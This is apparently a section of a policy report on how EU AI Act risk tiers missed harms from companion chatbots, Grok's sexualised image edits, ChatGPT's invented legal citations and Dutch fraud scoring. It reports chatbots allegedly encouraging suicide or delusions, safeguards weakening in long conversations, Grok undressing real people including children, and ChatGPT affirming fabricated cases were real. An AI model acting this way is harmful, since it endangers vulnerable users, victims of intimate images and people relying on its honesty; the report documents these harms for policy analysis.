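People had warned of the danger long before the Act. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA, wrote in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that brief contact with a simple program could cause delusional thinking in normal people. *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models* (2021), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, lists overreliance on humanlike chatbots among 21 risks. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, a companion app, to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. That August,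 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis.

Two early cases had also linked chatbots to harm. In March 2023, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported the suicide of a man who had spent six weeks confiding in a chatbot on an app called Chai. His widow blamed the chatbot. In October 2023, an English judge sentenced Jaswant Singh Chail to nine years for a plot to kill Queen Elizabeth II, after hearing that his Replika companion had encouraged him. In December 2023, EU negotiators settled the main terms of the AI Act and left ordinary chatbots in the transparency tier. Two cases were weak evidence, but in 2021 the Commission had accepted "serious concern" as a reason to list a use.

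The best-known death came in February 2024. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026), a review of AI harms, describes a 14-year-old who died by suicide after becoming dependent on an AI companion. His mother sued the maker, Character.AI, alleging that the product had encouraged his dependence and failed to respond to his suicidal thoughts. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

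Later lawsuits make allegations about ChatGPT, a general assistant that OpenAI did not sell as a companion. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued in August 2025. In June 2026, a Canadian mother alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). Two suits reported in July involve delusion or mania. One alleges that ChatGPT fed an Alabama woman's religious delusions before she took her own life (Harrison Dupré, *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic*, 2026). The other makes similar claims on behalf of a man with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt (Carroll, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

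Even a long list of lawsuits can't show that chatbots raise the suicide rate. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 9,000 of every 100 million chatbot users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect, and some of them would have discussed their plans with a chatbot. Chatbots may also persuade some people to seek help. Saved conversations are better evidence about an individual death because they show what the chatbot wrote and when.

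One likely cause of these harms is that safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. The people who talk longest may therefore be at most risk. Williams and Scurrell cite a survey in which 72% of US teenagers had used an AI companion. They calculate from it that about a fifth of those users spent at least as much time with AI as with friends.

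The EU has kept companion chatbots under observation without adding them to Annex III, but some US states have since gone further. New York has required companion services to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts since November 2025. A similar California law took effect in January 2026 and also requires services to remind users they know are minors to take breaks. The California law defines a companion chatbot partly by whether the system can meet a user's social needs, so a general assistant could qualify even if its maker doesn't call it a companion. From July 2027, the law will also require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, which will provide a count that doesn't depend on news reports. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025.

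### AI-made sexual images of real people

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulated deepfakes mainly by requiring labels, which do not help a woman whose colleagues are sharing a fake nude picture of her.

Lawmakers had plenty of evidence that deepfakes were used mainly for pornography. The security company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019, 96% of them pornographic. *Tackling Deepfakes in European Policy* (van Huijstee and colleagues, 2021), a study for the European Parliament, suggested adding deepfake applications to Annex III as one policy option. In January 2024, fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post drew tens of millions of views before the platform removed it.

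X also ranked risks itself. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess their services' risks every year. In its August 2025 report, X (2025) first rated each risk as if it had no safeguards, then rated the strength of its safeguards ("managed" is stronger than "defined"), and combined the two ratings to rate the remaining risk.

| Risk | Without safeguards | Safeguards | Remaining risk |
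|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist content | Critical | Defined | High |
| Illegal hate speech | Critical | Managed | Medium |
| Threats to public security | High | Defined | Medium |
| Child sexual abuse material | High | Managed | Low |
| Copyright infringement | Low | Defined | Low |

Child sexual abuse material therefore ended up in the same class as copyright infringement. If X had rated its safeguards one step lower, the remaining risk would have been medium, as it was for public security. Canada's interview pilot was also close to a threshold, and both organisations rated their own precautions. X also judged the reach of child abuse material to be only moderate because it accounted for a small share of user reports, but people who seek out this material have little reason to report it.

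X's report warned that generative AI tools could increase gender-based abuse, including intimate images shared without consent. But none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, the chatbot built into the platform, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concludes that X should have included it. X also had a specific warning in the same month as its report, when a journalist at *The Verge* found that the "spicy" setting of Grok's new video generator produced topless clips of Taylor Swift that the journalist had not asked for.

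In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. A short written request was enough, and Grok posted the edited images on X.

| Source | What it examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, a research group | More than 20,000 images, published on 5 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| *The New York Times* | Grok's posts over nine days | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, probably sexualised women |
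| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group | 20,000 of 4.6 million images from 29 December to 9 January | 65%, or 3 million, were sexualised, including about 23,000 of children |

The first row comes from AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). The second comes from The New York Times (2026), with its period taken from The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The third comes from Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The estimate for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000. The AI-assisted sorting could have added further errors. Both larger estimates count sexualised images, a broader category than illegal images.

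X first warned that users who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as those who uploaded it, according to CREATe, a research centre in Glasgow. As criticism grew, X admitted "lapses in safeguards". On 14 January, X said the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, but Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still undressed them. On 26 January, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had assessed Grok's risks before adding it to the platform, and said those risks "seem to have materialised" (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

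### The 2026 ban and its limits

Lawmakers moved these images from the AI Act's labelling tier to its banned tier less than two years after the Act came into force. They reached a political deal on 11 March, which The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) called direct fallout from the Grok scandal. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), followed in July, and the ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

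The ban applies to a provider that intends its system to make nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It also applies to a provider without that intention if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. An image generator that refuses most such requests, and whose maker fixes the gaps that users report, should therefore remain legal. A company that deploys someone else's system breaks the ban only if it uses the system to make such images.

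The second situation is a major change from Annex III, where the tier depends mostly on the provider's intended purpose. A provider can no longer avoid the rule by saying that it built a general image editor and users abused it.

However, the ban would miss some of the images that caused the scandal. For images of adults, it covers only realistic material that shows intimate parts or sexual acts. The regulation expressly excludes partly nude pictures that show neither, so an app that alters a photo of a real woman to show her in a bikini could remain outside the ban. Existing law also leaves a gap, because rules such as the Digital Services Act mainly address the spread of these images on platforms, not their creation, as Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, point out.

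Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce the old one. X already had to assess its systems, and pictures of child abuse are clearly illegal. The first day of the ban gives some support to this view, since nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). But the old rule applied only to very large platforms, so stricter enforcement against X would not have reached most of those sites. The ban lets regulators act directly against those sites.

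### A legal brief with invented cases

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, claiming that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. When Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, one of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for precedents. The brief his firm filed on 1 March 2023 cited several court decisions that Avianca's lawyers could not find because they did not exist. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the reply was yes.

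On 22 June, Judge Kevin Castel fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had stood by the invented cases after the court questioned them. He also dismissed Mata's claim because it came too late under an international treaty. Mata would therefore probably have lost even without the invented cases, but they wasted the time of the court and Avianca's lawyers. Invented cases could easily do more harm to a client who had the law on their side.

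OpenAI had not presented ChatGPT as a legal research tool. When it released the chatbot in November 2022, it warned that answers could sound plausible but be wrong. Its usage policy of March 2023 prohibited tailored legal advice unless a qualified person reviewed it. That safeguard worked only if the reviewer caught the mistakes, and in this case the qualified person had trusted the chatbot.

No law had ranked this use as dangerous. The EU's draft list did include legal research, but only for systems intended to help judges, and the final Annex III has the same limit. A system that a judge's office buys to find precedents is therefore high-risk, but a general assistant usually isn't, even if a lawyer copies its answer into a brief. The drafters had a reason for the difference, since a judge decides the case and a lawyer's opponent can check the brief. The opponent did check it in *Mata*,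 but a person who relies on a chatbot to decide whether to accept a settlement has no opponent to check its answer.

Weidinger and colleagues had already named bad advice in medicine and law as a risk in 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. Williams and Scurrell explain that the harm an error does can depend on who believes it. A lawyer who believes an invented court case can do more harm than a child who believes it, because the lawyer can present it to a judge.

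Courts and bar associations have so far responded mostly by regulating lawyers. In May 2023, a federal judge in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify that they had checked any AI-written text, and the American Bar Association issued guidance in July 2024. These measures have not ended the problem. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court decisions worldwide that dealt with material invented by AI. Many involved people representing themselves, whom professional rules for lawyers don't cover.

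### Welfare fraud scoring: ranked high after the harm

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a use that every version of the EU's list has treated as high-risk. In 2013, the Dutch tax administration began using software that scored childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to contain errors or fraud. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the software treated lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor, and that officials received no explanation of why a family's application had scored high.

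The software was only part of the cause. Dutch rules let officials reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, so some parents owed tens of thousands of euros. A fairer score would have spread the investigations differently but would not have reduced the penalties.

The harm occurred well before the Commission ranked AI uses by risk. In February 2020, when a Commission policy paper first suggested that AI in social security might belong in a high-risk category, the tax administration had already used the software for seven years. That December, a parliamentary committee described the treatment of families as an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned in January 2021. The Commission published its list three months later. In December 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million under existing privacy law.

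A high rank has not brought quick protection either, since the AI Act's postponed duties for such systems have still not taken effect.

### How the rankings missed these harms

| Reason for the low rank | Main example | Had anyone foreseen the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's intended purpose decided the tier | Legal research with ChatGPT | Yes, researchers named it in 2021 |
| Other people misuse the product | Fake sexual images | Yes, it was already common by 2019 |
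| Harm builds up over many conversations | Dependence and delusion | Yes in general, but apparently not the weakening of safeguards |
| The number of users grows quickly | ChatGPT and Grok | The kind of harm, but not its scale |

Classification by intended purpose works well when someone builds a system for one job. The Dutch tax administration wanted software to select suspicious applications, so a law could name that purpose and attach duties to it. A general assistant has no single purpose. Its provider may know that people ask it about their symptoms and court cases, but the product stays in a low tier as long as the provider doesn't promote those uses. Lawmakers could reduce this gap by considering how people use a product. For example, they could require a provider that logs millions of legal questions a month to test the accuracy of its legal answers, even if it never advertises that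 use.

Third-party misuse was the most clearly foreseen of the four. Its low rank partly reflected the view that the person who makes a fake nude image is the wrongdoer, so criminal law should deal with the matter and the toolmaker should only have to add a label. X's first warning to users followed the same reasoning. But a provider can block thousands of abusive requests with one software change, while the police have to find each offender separately. The 2026 ban therefore makes the provider responsible for foreseeable abuse.

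Slow harm is difficult to rank because the usual tests can't detect it. Suppose a chatbot's safeguards fail only after 200 messages. A developer who runs a million test conversations of ten messages each will find no failures, and could mistake this for overwhelming evidence of safety. Psychiatrists had foreseen the danger to vulnerable users, but they could not have known how a particular company's filters would behave in the third month of a conversation. Williams and Scurrell argue that finding this kind of harm requires monitoring after release. They cite a survey in which fewer than half of organisations monitored AI systems in use for accuracy, changes in performance and misuse.

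Rapid growth in use can make a reasonable ranking out of date. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a service with a million weekly users would have 1,500 such users in a week, and one with 500 million would have 750,000. Total harm could rise while the risk to each user falls, as Mengesha and colleagues estimated for chatbots' bad answers about self-harm. The Commission drew up its high-risk list 19 months before ChatGPT's release, when few people talked to a chatbot about anything important.

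With Grok, the growth came from distribution. Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, said earlier "nudifying" tools never had the reach or ease of use of a large platform (The New York Times' *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*). Safety staffing apparently did not keep pace. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot was growing toward an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

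An annual review is too slow for this kind of change. X's last report before the scandal covered the year to June 2025, and Grok then produced an estimated three million sexualised images in 11 days. Besides a yearly report, the Digital Services Act requires a platform to assess, before launch, any new feature likely to have a critical effect on its risks. The Commission is investigating whether X did so for Grok.
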